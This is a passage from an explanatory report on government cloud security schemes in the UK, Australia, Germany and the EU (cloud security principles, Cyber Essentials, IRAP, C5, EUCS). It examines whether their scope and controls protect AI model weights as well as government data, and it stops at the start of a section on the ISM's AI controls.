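# Government cloud security schemes in the UK, Australia, Germany and the EU, and whether they protect AI model weights

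## Background: cloud assurance, government data and model weights

Government cloud security schemes are published requirements that help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is safe enough for official information. Some are only advice, and others include an inspection by an outside assessor. The UK, Australia and Germany each run at least one, and the European Union has drafted one but not adopted it. The schemes apply to cloud services in general, and they are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) products because most people use large AI models through the cloud.

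A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When a government buys an AI service, both the information it puts into the service and the model itself, which usually belongs to someone else, are therefore worth stealing. The schemes clearly cover the government's information. It is less clear whether they also require the company that trained the model to protect its weights, and the answer depends on a few distinctions that sales material and press reports often fail to make.

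### Service models and shared responsibility

Cloud computing means renting computing resources on demand over a network. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing on a proposed EU law, explains that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts cloud services by what the customer receives. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets raw processing, storage or networking, typically a virtual machine on which it installs its own operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider adds tools for deploying and running the customer's own applications. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer gets a finished program, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing tool.

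One purchase can involve several cloud service models. Suppose a ministry gives its staff a chatbot that summarises case files. The AI developer that trained the model sells the chatbot as a finished product, so the ministry is buying software as a service. The developer runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company, so the developer is buying infrastructure as a service. When a caseworker pastes in a file, the text goes to a rented machine that holds a copy of the model's weights. The machine runs the model on the text, a step known as inference, and sends back a summary. The ministry may have a contract with the developer but not with the cloud company.

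Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between a cloud provider and the customer who builds on its service. In the example, the cloud company guards the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine into many virtual ones. The developer looks after the operating system, the chatbot application and its own engineers' access. The ministry decides who gets an account and which files staff may paste in. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns customers in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that their duties differ greatly between types of service. Even under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider has to keep intruders out of its data centres and keep one tenant out of another's virtual machine. Guidance for small organisations can put the split too bluntly. IASME's *Applying the five controls to cloud services* tells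 applicants to the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme that under IaaS the provider supplies only the hardware and the user organisation must do all of the security.

A customer can hand duties to a cloud provider but still bears the consequences of a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, tells executives that they cannot outsource the risk to their data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. But it advises them to choose services where the provider does most of the work, because the provider has more security staff and knows its own systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice when it refreshed its cloud guidance in 2022, according to WiredGov's *Organisations offered streamlined guidance to help them move to the cloud*.

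Delegation makes security harder for the ministry to check. In *Cloud assessment and authorisation* (2020), the Australian Signals Directorate lists reduced visibility of the physical and virtualisation layers among the risks of moving to the cloud. The ministry cannot walk through the cloud company's data halls or read the developer's access logs, so it has to rely on somebody else's account of them. Governments have developed several forms that such an account can take.

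### Guidance, attestation, certification and authorisation

Guidance is advice on good security that involves no inspection. The UK's cloud security principles are an example. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reported that under an early edition, the buyer decides which principles matter for its intended use and how much assurance, if any, it needs on each. A provider may say that it follows all of them, and a ministry buying the service may accept this or ask for proof.

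Attestation is an independent auditor's report on whether a provider's controls meet stated criteria. For Germany's C5 catalogue, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes the criteria, and independent auditors examine providers against them. According to the German hosting company centron, the result is not a certificate with a seal but a report in which the provider describes its system and the auditor gives an opinion on whether it meets the criteria. Attestation is easily confused with certification. The news site heise online, for example, wrote in *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* that German digital healthcare requires a "Type 2 certification", although C5 provides for an attestation.

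Certification ends with a formal certificate that a product, service or organisation meets a scheme's requirements. Cyber Essentials issues certificates to organisations. The planned EU cloud scheme, EUCS, would issue them for cloud services, and the European Commission promises that every member state will recognise a certificate issued under an EU scheme. No provider can yet hold an EUCS certificate. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reported in February 2026 that a final draft was still pending. The European Commission expects work on EUCS to resume on the basis of the revised Cybersecurity Act it proposed in January 2026.

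Authorisation is a government body's own decision to use a system and accept its remaining risks. In Australia, an authorising officer in the agency must accept these risks before the system handles government information, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Consumer Guide* (2025). Assessments under IRAP, the Infosec Registered Assessors Program, provide the evidence for that decision. Under its *IRAP policy and procedures* (2026), the Directorate endorses suitably qualified professionals as assessors. An assessor reports on a system's strengths and weaknesses, much as an auditor does for C5, but does not recommend for or against authorisation. The Directorate forbids providers from advertising an assessed service as certified or approved by IRAP or the Australian government.

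A ministry therefore cannot rely only on a good report on the cloud company, because the report may cover physical security and the rented machines but nothing that the developer installed on them, including the chatbot. Australia uses separate assessments for the infrastructure provider, the software provider and the agency's own set-up, and the agency's assessment draws on the other two.

### Scope

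The scope of an assessment is the systems, sites, staff and services it examined. Even a good result gives no assurance about anything outside the scope, so the scope statement is the first thing to read in any attestation or certificate, before the name of the scheme.

A C5 attestation can be narrow in scope. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) announces an unrestricted C5 attestation, based on an audit report dated 12 June 2026, of the company's internal controls for providing one cloud service, "ccloud³ / Managed Cloud". The attestation supports no conclusion about any other centron product, or about systems that aren't used to deliver that service. Its type and the edition of the catalogue used also limit what a buyer can infer. It is a Type 1 attestation, which addresses the design of controls at a point in time, whereas a Type 2 attestation shows that the provider applied them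 effectively over a period, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025). The auditor used the 2020 edition, although the BSI had published a new one on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. This was legitimate because the new edition becomes binding only for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, as the audit firm KPMG notes.

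The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of scope. It distinguishes the assessment boundary, which covers what the assessor examines, from the authorisation boundary, which covers what the agency approves for use. An agency should not approve anything that assessors have not examined, and it may approve fewer services than the provider submitted. The Directorate states that IRAP assessments generally focus on particular systems and services rather than an entire environment. Assessors must identify and justify anything they leave out.

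IRAP assessors must use judgement to set the boundary of an assessment. They have to consider the people, processes, technologies and facilities that a system relies on or that affect its security, and whether the assessment covers test and development environments as well as live ones. A provider's office network may fall inside the boundary if staff administer the cloud service from it, depending on how well the provider has separated the two. The same question could arise for an AI developer's office network, test systems and training systems, and an assessor could reasonably include or exclude each of them.

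### Customer data and model weights

Customer data is what the customer puts into a service or produces by using it. In the example, it includes the case files, the caseworkers' questions and the chatbot's summaries. It is stored in the chatbot service, in its logs and backups, and on the ministry's own computers.

The weights follow a different path from the ministry's data, and most of it comes before the ministry starts using the model. During training, a large cluster of machines repeatedly adjusts the weights and saves copies, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash does not destroy the work. A developer may keep many checkpoints in bulk storage. Researchers load copies onto other machines to test the model, compress it or train it further. After that, the developer puts a copy on the machines that answer customers. Training needs far more computing power than deployment, as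 the European Parliament briefing notes, so the two may well take place in different data centres, under different cloud contracts or on machines that the developer owns. A thief needs only one copy and can take it from the least protected of these places.

The likely thieves overlap but are not the same. A foreign intelligence service might want the ministry's files for what they reveal about policy or named people, while a criminal gang might want them for extortion. The danger can also come from inside the supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate asks agencies to consider provider staff who look at customer data without permission, and foreign governments that compel a provider to hand over data without the customer's knowledge. The UK government's early *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* adds malicious customers of the same service.

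Those most likely to steal weights are states and rival developers that want a capable model without the cost of training it, criminals who want one without safeguards, and insiders who could sell to any of them. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that six China-based AI firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on its answers. Distillation does not copy the weights themselves, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has stolen them, but it suggests that some firms will go to considerable trouble to get the capabilities they contain.

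Leaks of government files and model weights harm different people. If the ministry's files leak, it faces legal and political consequences, and the people named in them lose their privacy. The ministry may lose nothing from a leak of the weights, but the developer loses exclusive control of a very expensive product. The thief can run the model on private machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters, usage logs and account bans, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Nobody can recall the copy, and if the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, the leak may harm people who never dealt with the developer or the ministry.

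This largely explains why buyers write rules about their own data. They bear that loss and answer for it in law. The Directorate reminds Australian agencies that they cannot transfer their accountability under government security policy to a provider. The controls it suggests therefore guard against intrusion by the provider. They include encryption keys that the customer manages, customer approval before provider staff open any data, and contract terms that make the provider disclose improper access. Model weights, however, belong to the developer, which has to guard them against the cloud company and even the customers, among others. An encryption key that the ministry controls does not protect a checkpoint in the developer's storage.

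Weights and customer data overlap in places. A machine that performs inference holds them together, so a locked door or a promptly patched operating system protects both. If the developer trains a special version of the model on the ministry's case files, the new weights may retain fragments of those files, which gives the ministry its own reason to care who copies them. Any protection that a government scheme gives to weights will most likely start from overlaps like these.

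### A test for the schemes

This report asks whether the text of a scheme, or the stated scope of a real certificate or attestation, covers systems that hold weights but serve no government customer, such as the developer's training cluster, checkpoint storage and research machines. The answer is yes if a rule obliges providers to include such systems, or if a certificate's scope names them or covers the developer's whole organisation. If the scope is limited to one named service, as centron's is, the answer is no for any system that the service does not depend on.

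A scheme could cover a training cluster and still require too little security to protect the model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for weights, based on how strong an attacker each should stop. These levels provide a standard for assessing the schemes' controls.

The UK appears twice in the table because its two instruments produce different outputs.

| Country | Scheme | Issuing body | Type of output | Status in December 2026 |
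|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cloud security principles | National Cyber Security Centre | Guidance | In use; refreshed in 2022 |
| UK | Cyber Essentials | National Cyber Security Centre, with IASME as delivery partner | Certificate | In use |
| Australia | IRAP | Australian Signals Directorate, which endorses the assessors | Assessment report, which informs an agency's authorisation | In use; current policy and procedures date from May 2026 |
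| Germany | C5 | BSI | Attestation by an independent auditor | In use; 2026 edition binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027 |
| EU | EUCS | ENISA drafts, European Commission adopts | Certificate | Not adopted; work expected to resume |

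## The United Kingdom: cloud security principles and Cyber Essentials

The UK government offers public bodies two ways to judge a supplier's security. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) 14 cloud security principles help a buyer assess one cloud service. Cyber Essentials certifies all or a defined part of the IT that a supplier uses to run its business. A scheme that examines the organisation could cover copies of a model's weights that an assessment of the service would miss.

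### The 14 principles

The principles date from 2014. Before then, an accreditation scheme based on "Impact Levels" described how secure a cloud service was. In 2015 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told public-sector customers that the scheme had ended and that the new guidance would help them make their own decisions. CESG, then the information security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote the first edition, and the NCSC took over its work in 2016. In July 2026 the NCSC's *Cloud security guidance* still included the principles, alongside a "lightweight" framework and some vendors' responses.

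Each principle sets a goal and lets the provider choose how to meet it. The table paraphrases the NCSC's short statements of these goals, which the consultancy GRC Solutions reproduces in *Guidance for conducting your due diligence when outsourcing to a Cloud service*.

| No. | Principle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data in transit protection | Nobody can read or alter user data as it crosses a network |
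| 2 | Asset protection and resilience | The customer's data, and the equipment that stores or processes it, have adequate protection |
| 3 | Separation between customers | One customer cannot reach or disrupt another's service or data |
| 4 | Governance framework | The provider coordinates and directs the management of the service |
| 5 | Operational security | The provider runs the service in a way that impedes, detects or prevents attacks |
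| 6 | Personnel security | The provider audits and limits what its staff can do |
| 7 | Secure development | The provider designs, builds and deploys the service to reduce threats to it |
| 8 | Supply chain security | The provider's own suppliers support the principles it claims to meet |
| 9 | Secure user management | The customer has tools to manage its use of the service securely |
| 10 | Identity and authentication | Only authenticated and authorised users can reach the service |
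| 11 | External interface protection | The provider identifies and defends every exposed interface |
| 12 | Secure service administration | The provider treats its administration systems as valuable targets |
| 13 | Audit information and alerting | The customer gets the logs it needs to monitor access to its service and data |
| 14 | Secure use of the service | The provider makes it easy for the customer to protect its data |

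### How a buyer uses the principles

Under the Cloud First policy, a government department can choose an alternative to the cloud only if it can show that the alternative is better value for money. The official guidance *Securing your cloud environment for services*, last updated in October 2024, explains how to choose a supplier. The department looks for one that meets the cloud security principles its service needs. If the supplier cannot meet a principle, the department checks whether its own team can. The department also has to configure its side of the service, including access control, encryption and logging, and audit it regularly.

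The buyer then has to decide what evidence to accept. CESG's *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014) described the options. Newer guidance has replaced it, but its warnings remain useful. If a provider merely asserts that it meets a principle, the buyer depends on the provider's honesty and accuracy. A contractual commitment is better if the clause is specific and measurable. A third party can review the provider's assertions, but the review may not follow a recognised standard.

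CESG was also cautious about certificates, because a certificate's scope may not cover the principle in question, and the auditor may have confirmed only that a control exists or that the provider has a policy on it. CESG had more confidence in a certificate when a suitably qualified person had also reviewed its scope and the controls behind it. Independent testing can show that controls work, but only at the time of the test, so the provider has to repeat it as the service changes. A provider can also have a security architect review its design, or build the service from independently assured components, but neither step shows that the provider configured everything correctly.

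Oracle (2024) is an example of what a buyer may receive. The brief goes through the principles one by one for Oracle's cloud infrastructure, with some specific answers. For example, staff who administer the production network must connect through a virtual private network and use a hardware key, and Oracle logs all administrative access. But the brief is an assertion in CESG's terms, and it opens with a disclaimer that it cannot form part of any contract with Oracle and that customers should not rely on it in purchasing decisions.

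Some of Oracle's answers don't address the principle. For principle 12, on the provider's own administration systems, Oracle lists the console, programming interfaces and other tools that customers use to manage their resources. Its combined answer to principles 5 and 6 covers patching, monitoring, incidents and change control but not how Oracle screens its staff, so a buyer would have to ask about that.

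No official body grades such a document, and the principles have no pass mark, so a provider's claim to comply with them is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A well-staffed department can use this freedom to press for tests where its risks are greatest, but a small public body may not have anyone who would notice a missing answer.

### Whose assets the principles cover

Four of the principles cover the places and people from which a thief would most likely get a copy of the weights. Their wording shows whose assets the NCSC had in mind.

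Principle 2, asset protection and resilience, covers "your data (and the assets storing or processing it)" in the current wording, which Oracle quotes. "Your" refers to the customer, and CESG's 2014 edition said "consumer data" instead. The principle therefore covers a provider's equipment only if it stores or processes customer data. The machine that runs a ministry's chatbot is covered, and the model weights loaded on it benefit from the same locked data hall. The principle does not extend to a storage system that holds old checkpoints but never any customer data.

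CESG's detailed advice under principle 2 was slightly broader on old equipment. It said providers should identify any equipment that might hold customer data, credentials or configuration information for the service, and wipe, remove or destroy components that contain sensitive data. This advice would probably cover a discarded drive from the chatbot's servers, even if the drive held only weights, but it would not cover a drive from the developer's research cluster, because it concerns equipment used to deliver the service.

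Principle 3 protects customers from one another. CESG worried that a malicious or compromised customer might interfere with another's service or data, and advised buyers to find out what kinds of customer they would be sharing with. Two ministries that use the same chatbot normally share one set of weights, which belongs to neither of them, so separation means keeping each ministry's conversations from the other. A customer who trains a rival model on the chatbot's answers does not breach Principle 3, because it sees only its own conversations.

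When the developer is itself a customer renting machines from a cloud company, however, separation should stop other tenants from reading the developer's weights out of memory or storage. CESG noted that software built on rented infrastructure may inherit some of that infrastructure's separation, so the ministry may also benefit.

Principle 6 concerns the provider's staff. An older version, which AWS's *Principle 6* reproduces in guidance for health-service customers, called for a high degree of confidence in staff with access to "your data and systems" and recommended screening and training. The current one-line version is about auditing and constraining the provider's personnel and doesn't mention any asset. The principles exist to help someone choose a cloud service, so a buyer will normally ask about the staff who can affect that service. Read literally, the current version could also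 cover a researcher with access to an unreleased model, although a researcher who can copy a checkpoint but cannot log in to the live chatbot is no threat to the ministry's case files.

Principle 12 comes closest to protecting weights, because it concerns the provider's own systems. Administrators need powerful access to run a service, so an attacker who takes over their tools can bypass other controls. The older text in AWS's *Principle 12* warns that such an attacker could "steal or manipulate large volumes of data", and does not limit this to customers' data. An administrator who can log in to the chatbot's servers can usually copy the weights from them, so following principle 12 makes this theft harder. But the principle covers only systems used to administer the cloud service, so it would apply to the developer's training cluster only if the same administration system controlled both.

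The principles can protect weights more directly if the developer applies them as a buyer. When it rents a training cluster, its weights are customer data to the cloud company, and the developer can sensibly ask the company about all 14 principles. But it does not have to ask, and the ministry has no right to see the answers unless its contract provides for that.

### How guidance becomes a contract duty

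A department can make the principles binding on its suppliers. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers welfare benefits and state pensions, did this in its *Cloud computing security policy* (2026), updated in March. All cloud services used for DWP data must align with the 14 principles. The department's procurement and legal teams must ensure that every cloud contract includes clauses to enforce the policy, particularly on incident notification, help with forensic investigations and the location of data. Departing from the policy requires a full risk assessment and documented approval.

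Even here, the policy sets no numerical threshold for "align". The department must investigate a provider before awarding a contract, and may review independent audit reports to do so. Other parts of the policy are more exact. Providers must use phishing-resistant authentication for privileged access, and the department must keep appropriate control over the encryption keys for its sensitive data.

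The policy excludes supplier services that do not process, store or transmit DWP data. If an AI developer sold the department a chatbot, the policy would therefore cover the inference machines but not a separate training cluster. Providers must disclose any embedded AI service that may access DWP data, and they may not use that data to train or fine-tune a model unless a formal agreement authorises it. These rules help keep the department's data out of the weights, but they do not require the developer to protect the weights from theft.

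The policy could extend a little further in two ways. If the department authorised fine-tuning on its data, the machines used would be processing DWP data, so the policy would cover them. The policy also defines a security incident broadly enough to include unauthorised access to a supplier's asset that provides a service to the department. The copy of the weights behind the department's chatbot is arguably such an asset, so the developer might have to report its theft, though this is a much weaker duty than having to prevent it. However, the clause that providers must accept in their contracts covers only incidents affecting DWP data.

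### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is much more prescriptive than the cloud principles. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out its requirements under five technical controls, which apply to devices and, in adapted form, to cloud services:

- Firewalls: a firewall must protect every device in scope and block unauthenticated incoming connections by default. The organisation must change default administrator passwords and keep the firewall's settings page off the internet, unless it has a documented need and adds further protection.
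- Secure configuration: the organisation removes accounts and software it does not need, changes default or guessable passwords and turns off features that run files automatically. A device that someone unlocks in person needs a PIN, password or biometric check, with protection against repeated guessing.
- Security update management: software must be licensed and supported. The organisation has 14 days to install an update that fixes a critical or high-risk flaw, which includes any flaw scoring 7 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. The same deadline applies if the vendor gives no severity.
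- User access control: the organisation approves each account, removes it when nobody needs it and keeps administrator accounts separate from everyday work such as email. Users must log in to cloud services with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which combines a password, for example, with a prompt on a trusted phone.
- Malware protection: each device needs either anti-malware software or a list of approved applications that blocks everything else.

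The NCSC's requirements divide these tasks between the applicant and its cloud provider more carefully than IASME's guidance for small organisations does. Under infrastructure as a service, the two normally share the work on firewalls, configuration, updates and malware. The applicant alone handles user access control, for this and every other type of cloud service. The applicant also remains responsible for the overall result and must make sure that the contract, or documents it refers to, commits the provider to doing its share.

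### Self-assessment, Plus and annual renewal

Cyber Essentials has two levels with the same technical requirements. At the basic level, the organisation answers a questionnaire about its own systems, a senior representative confirms the answers, and a certification body marks them. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems. The tests include scans for known vulnerabilities and checks on a sample of devices that updates, malware protection and MFA work as the organisation described. A Plus certificate is therefore stronger evidence that the organisation meets the requirements.

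A certificate lasts 12 months, after which the organisation has to be assessed again. Experts from the NCSC and IASME also review the requirements every year, according to IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025). Version 3.3 of the requirements took effect on 27 April 2026, and IASME's *Important Update* (2026) confirms that the five controls stayed the same.

The 2026 version made the scheme stricter in places. It added a definition of cloud services and stated that applicants cannot exclude them from scope. Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics* reports that an organisation must now use MFA on its cloud services to pass, and can fail automatically if it doesn't fix high-risk flaws promptly. These changes are useful for an AI developer because a stolen password to a cloud account is one of the simplest ways to reach stored weights.

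### When suppliers need a certificate

Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most organisations, but central government requires it for certain contracts. The Cabinet Office introduced the rule in 2014 and reissued it in February 2025 as Procurement Policy Note 014. Departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies must ask for Cyber Essentials when a supplier will handle personal information about citizens, such as home addresses or bank details, or about government staff, such as payroll records. The rule also covers IT systems and services designed to store or process data classified as OFFICIAL, the tier that includes most routine government business. A supplier without a certificate can offer independently verified evidence that it has equivalent controls.

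A chatbot that summarises case files would very likely meet these conditions. If the ministry buys it directly from the developer, the developer needs a certificate or equivalent evidence. If the ministry buys it from a reseller, the reseller is the supplier, and the developer may need a certificate only if the contract passes the requirement down.

This purchasing rule applies to contracts that involve the government's data and systems, so a developer that sells nothing to government does not need a certificate under it, however capable its models are. The UK's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI and its Cyber Security and Resilience legislation are separate.

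### What a Cyber Essentials certificate covers

The Cyber Essentials definition of data covers model weights more clearly than anything in the cloud security principles does. The NCSC defines organisational data as any electronic data belonging to the applicant, such as emails, documents and financial data. Weights belong to the developer, so they fit the definition when the developer is the applicant, even if no customer has ever used the model.

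The assessment should cover all the IT that the organisation uses for its business or, if necessary, a well-defined and separately managed "sub-set". A sub-set is a part of the organisation whose network is separated from the rest by a firewall or a virtual network boundary. The applicant must define the scope by the business unit that manages it, its network boundary and its physical location, and agree it with the certification body before the assessment starts. The applicant must justify any exclusions, and the scope must include end-user devices such as laptops.

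If an AI developer certifies its whole organisation, the certificate covers systems that hold model weights even if they serve no government customer. The scope includes the laptops of researchers and sales staff, employees' own devices if they use them to reach company data or services, and the cloud accounts where the developer trains models and stores checkpoints. The developer must require MFA on those accounts, remove them when staff leave and install urgent updates on its training servers within 14 days. A server that never contacts the internet itself is still subject to the requirements if it accepts connections from an internet-connected laptop.

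A partial Cyber Essentials certificate may not cover the systems that hold a developer's model weights. The developer could define its government sales unit as a sub-set and leave out a research network in its own data centre, if it can justify this to the assessor. It is less clear whether it could leave out a rented training cluster. Under the requirements, any cloud service that hosts the organisation's data or services must be in scope. Read literally, this brings in every cloud account that holds weights, even for a partial certificate. An assessor might instead apply the rule only to the sub-set's cloud services, because otherwise a large company could hardly certify one unit on its own. A buyer would have to ask whether the cluster is in scope.

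Even a whole-organisation assessment excludes devices that belong to a contractor or an outside administrator, though the applicant must still confirm that any of these devices using its data and services are correctly configured. It also excludes bespoke components of web applications, for which the NCSC refers applicants to a separate code on software security. Certification therefore doesn't cover the quality of the code a developer wrote for its own chatbot, which is the product the ministry is buying.

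The five controls are modest. IASME presents them as protection against the most common cyber attacks, such as those that exploit an old flaw or a guessable password. They do not require an organisation to encrypt its stored files, record who opens them or limit how much data can leave its network. An employee with legitimate access could therefore copy a set of weights without breaching any of the controls. They also offer little protection against an attacker with the money and patience to find a flaw for which no update exists.

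### Evidence that Cyber Essentials works

The statistic that the government and IASME quote most often is that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. It compares organisations that chose to certify with organisations that did not. Those that certify may already take security more seriously, employ better IT staff or work in less exposed industries, so some of the gap would probably remain even if the scheme had no effect. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because an organisation cannot claim for a theft it never notices, and someone could easily copy a model's weights without being noticed.

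In October 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an impact evaluation of Cyber Essentials that Pye Tait Consulting had based largely on surveys and interviews. About four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is good evidence that users value the scheme but weaker evidence that it prevents breaches, because the respondents had paid for certification and few could know which attacks it had stopped.

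*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), a technical study by Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University, avoids the problem that organisations choose whether to certify. It assessed how 200 vulnerabilities exploitable over the internet would affect small companies' networks with and without the controls. The controls wholly or partly mitigated nearly all of them. This supports the claim that the five controls work against the attacks they were designed for, at least when an organisation applies them properly. The result does not extend to insiders or unpublished vulnerabilities, and the networks were far simpler than an AI developer's.

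About 3% of UK businesses reported holding Cyber Essentials in the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, and roughly one in eight had heard of it. This low uptake worsens the selection problem in the insurance figures, because such a small minority is unlikely to resemble businesses in general. It also suggests that most companies feel little pressure to get a certificate unless government or another customer requires one.

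## Australia: IRAP assessments

Australian agencies have less freedom than British departments to decide what evidence to accept from a cloud provider. The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's security policy for its own agencies, requires an IRAP assessor to examine an outsourced cloud service before an agency puts its information there. The assessor tests the service against the *Information security manual* (ISM), a catalogue of controls that the Australian Signals Directorate revises every quarter. Recent editions include controls on artificial intelligence.

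### Who must comply, and at which level

According to the government's Digital Transformation Agency, non-corporate Commonwealth entities, including the main departments, must apply the PSPF. For government-owned companies, applying it is only better practice. A private company must follow PSPF controls if a contract, deed or direction requires it to, according to the law firm Mallesons.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says organisations must comply with the ISM only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them. Leaving aside critical infrastructure law, an AI developer that sells nothing to the Australian government therefore has no duty to hire an assessor. A developer that wants government customers does need an assessment, because agencies cannot use its service without one.

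Each ISM control is marked with the levels of information sensitivity it applies to. PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's three security classifications. The ISM has no separate marking for OFFICIAL, which covers routine government business.

| Information | ISM marking | Who assesses an outsourced cloud service | Who authorises its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | NC (non-classified) | IRAP assessor | The agency's chief information security officer, or a delegate |
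| OFFICIAL: Sensitive | OS | IRAP assessor | As above |
| PROTECTED | P | IRAP assessor | As above |
| SECRET | S | IRAP assessor | As above |
| TOP SECRET | TS | The Directorate's own assessors, or their delegates | The Directorate's Director-General, or a delegate |

At SECRET and TOP SECRET, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for procurement and outsourcing* (2026) also rule out public clouds. An agency may use only a private cloud or a community cloud (one shared by a limited group of customers).

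### From hiring an assessor to the report

Suppose the developer of the case-file chatbot wants to sell it to an Australian department for use with PROTECTED information. The developer picks an IRAP assessor from the Australian Signals Directorate's public list and agrees a price with them. Assessors do not work for the Directorate, but it must endorse them. To be endorsed, candidates need Australian citizenship, a security clearance, recognised professional qualifications and at least five years' experience in information security. They must also complete a training course and score at least 80% in its exam.

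Because the provider chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a commercial reason to be lenient. The Directorate's policy limits this by requiring assessors to declare any conflict of interest at least seven business days before they start, and the Directorate can stop an assessment if it isn't satisfied. An assessor has a conflict if they or an affiliated company helped build the system or advised on its security. Assessors may not sign a confidentiality agreement that would keep their report from the Directorate, which can call in any report for review and withdraw an assessor's endorsement. New assessors must submit every report they complete. These rules should catch careless work and obvious conflicts, but a provider can still look for an assessor it expects to be lenient.

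The assessor then sets the boundary of the assessment. Under the ISM, the assessor, the system's owner and the authorising officer should first agree the scope, type and extent of the work. A developer that commissions an assessment before it has a government customer has no authorising officer to consult, so it will probably have more influence over the boundary. For the chatbot, the boundary would certainly include the inference machines, the application and the tools engineers use to administer them.

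The assessor then checks that the developer has correctly implemented each control marked for PROTECTED systems and that it works as intended. For the ISM's control on limiting the rate of queries to an AI model, an assessor might read the configuration and then send queries until the chatbot refuses them. Another control calls for vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) shortened the maximum interval between these tests from a year to six months, so an assessor would want to see recent results.

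An IRAP assessment produces at least a report and a security controls matrix, which covers the controls one by one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Assessment Report Template* (2025) has sections for the system boundary, for strengths and weaknesses, and for "dependencies and inheritance", where the assessor records what the system relies on others to provide. A buyer would look there to see how much of the chatbot's security depends on the cloud company it runs on. The template also has space for guidance to customers on their own responsibilities.

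### The agency's own assessment and decision

The department needs the developer's report and matrix, but the IRAP policy does not require a private company to provide them. The Directorate "strongly encourages" vendors to share both documents with potential government customers. Government bodies that provide services to other agencies, however, must supply their reports.

Even a thorough report on the chatbot does not cover how the department uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells Commonwealth entities to also hire IRAP assessors for their own cloud systems, except at TOP SECRET, and for their duties under shared responsibility. In the example, the department's assessor would check who has accounts, how staff log in, which files they can upload and where the department keeps its logs. The developer's assessor could not have tested any of this, because the department had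 not yet set it up.

The authorising officer, normally the department's chief information security officer, then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. The officer should receive the assessment report, the system's plans for security, incident response, change management and monitoring, and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The officer can authorise the chatbot indefinitely, refuse it, or allow it with constraints such as an expiry date or fewer functions. A serious incident, a major design change or the discovery that a control doesn't work may lead to a fresh assessment, after which the officer can restrict the system or withdraw authorisation.

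Two departments can reasonably make different decisions based on the same report, because one may need the chatbot only for published documents while the other wants to give it the personal details of people under investigation.

### Why no service is "IRAP certified"

Cloud companies have often described their services as IRAP certified, which is understandable because the Directorate certified systems until 2020, according to the assessment firm Cybernion. But the current IRAP policy states that the Directorate "does not accredit, certify, endorse or register any system under IRAP", and the Directorate will ask a company to withdraw any claim to the contrary.

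The approved wording for advertisements is that a company "has completed an IRAP assessment" of a named system against the ISM controls for a stated classification. This is accurate, but a buyer learns little from it because an assessment has no pass mark, and a provider can complete one even if the report lists serious weaknesses. "Assessed at PROTECTED" means only that the assessor used the PROTECTED controls, not that the service met all of them or that any agency has approved it for PROTECTED information.

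The lack of certification also makes it hard to tell how many services have been assessed. The Directorate publishes a list of assessors but does not register systems, so the figures generally come from providers. They are difficult to compare because one provider may count a large platform as a single service, while another may count each of its components.

### The 24-month rule

An agency may rely on a cloud provider's assessment only if it is no more than 24 months old. Cybernion's *How Often Do You Need an IRAP Assessment?* (2026) attributes this rule to requirement 0109 of the PSPF, and adds that a material change to the system or a new agency customer can require an earlier reassessment. The article was published in June 2026, shortly before the Department of Home Affairs issued a new edition of the PSPF on 1 July (*PSPF Annual Release*, 2026). The September 2026 ISM also recommends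 that providers of cloud services up to SECRET undergo an IRAP assessment at least every 24 months, using the latest ISM available before the assessment begins or a later one.

Large providers routinely repeat their IRAP assessments. Microsoft (2026) says that it has paid for assessments since 2015 and repeats them every 24 months, most recently for Azure, Dynamics 365 and Microsoft 365. For repeat assessments, the Australian Signals Directorate advises assessors to concentrate on new services and on changes to the system or the ISM since the last assessment.

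The ISM, however, changes about eight times in two years. An assessment that began in November 2025 would normally have used the September 2025 edition. In December 2025 the Directorate added controls on the origin of model weights and on the rate of queries to a model. Unless something triggered an earlier review, an agency could rely on that assessment until late 2027 even though nobody had tested either control.

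### The ISM's AI controls

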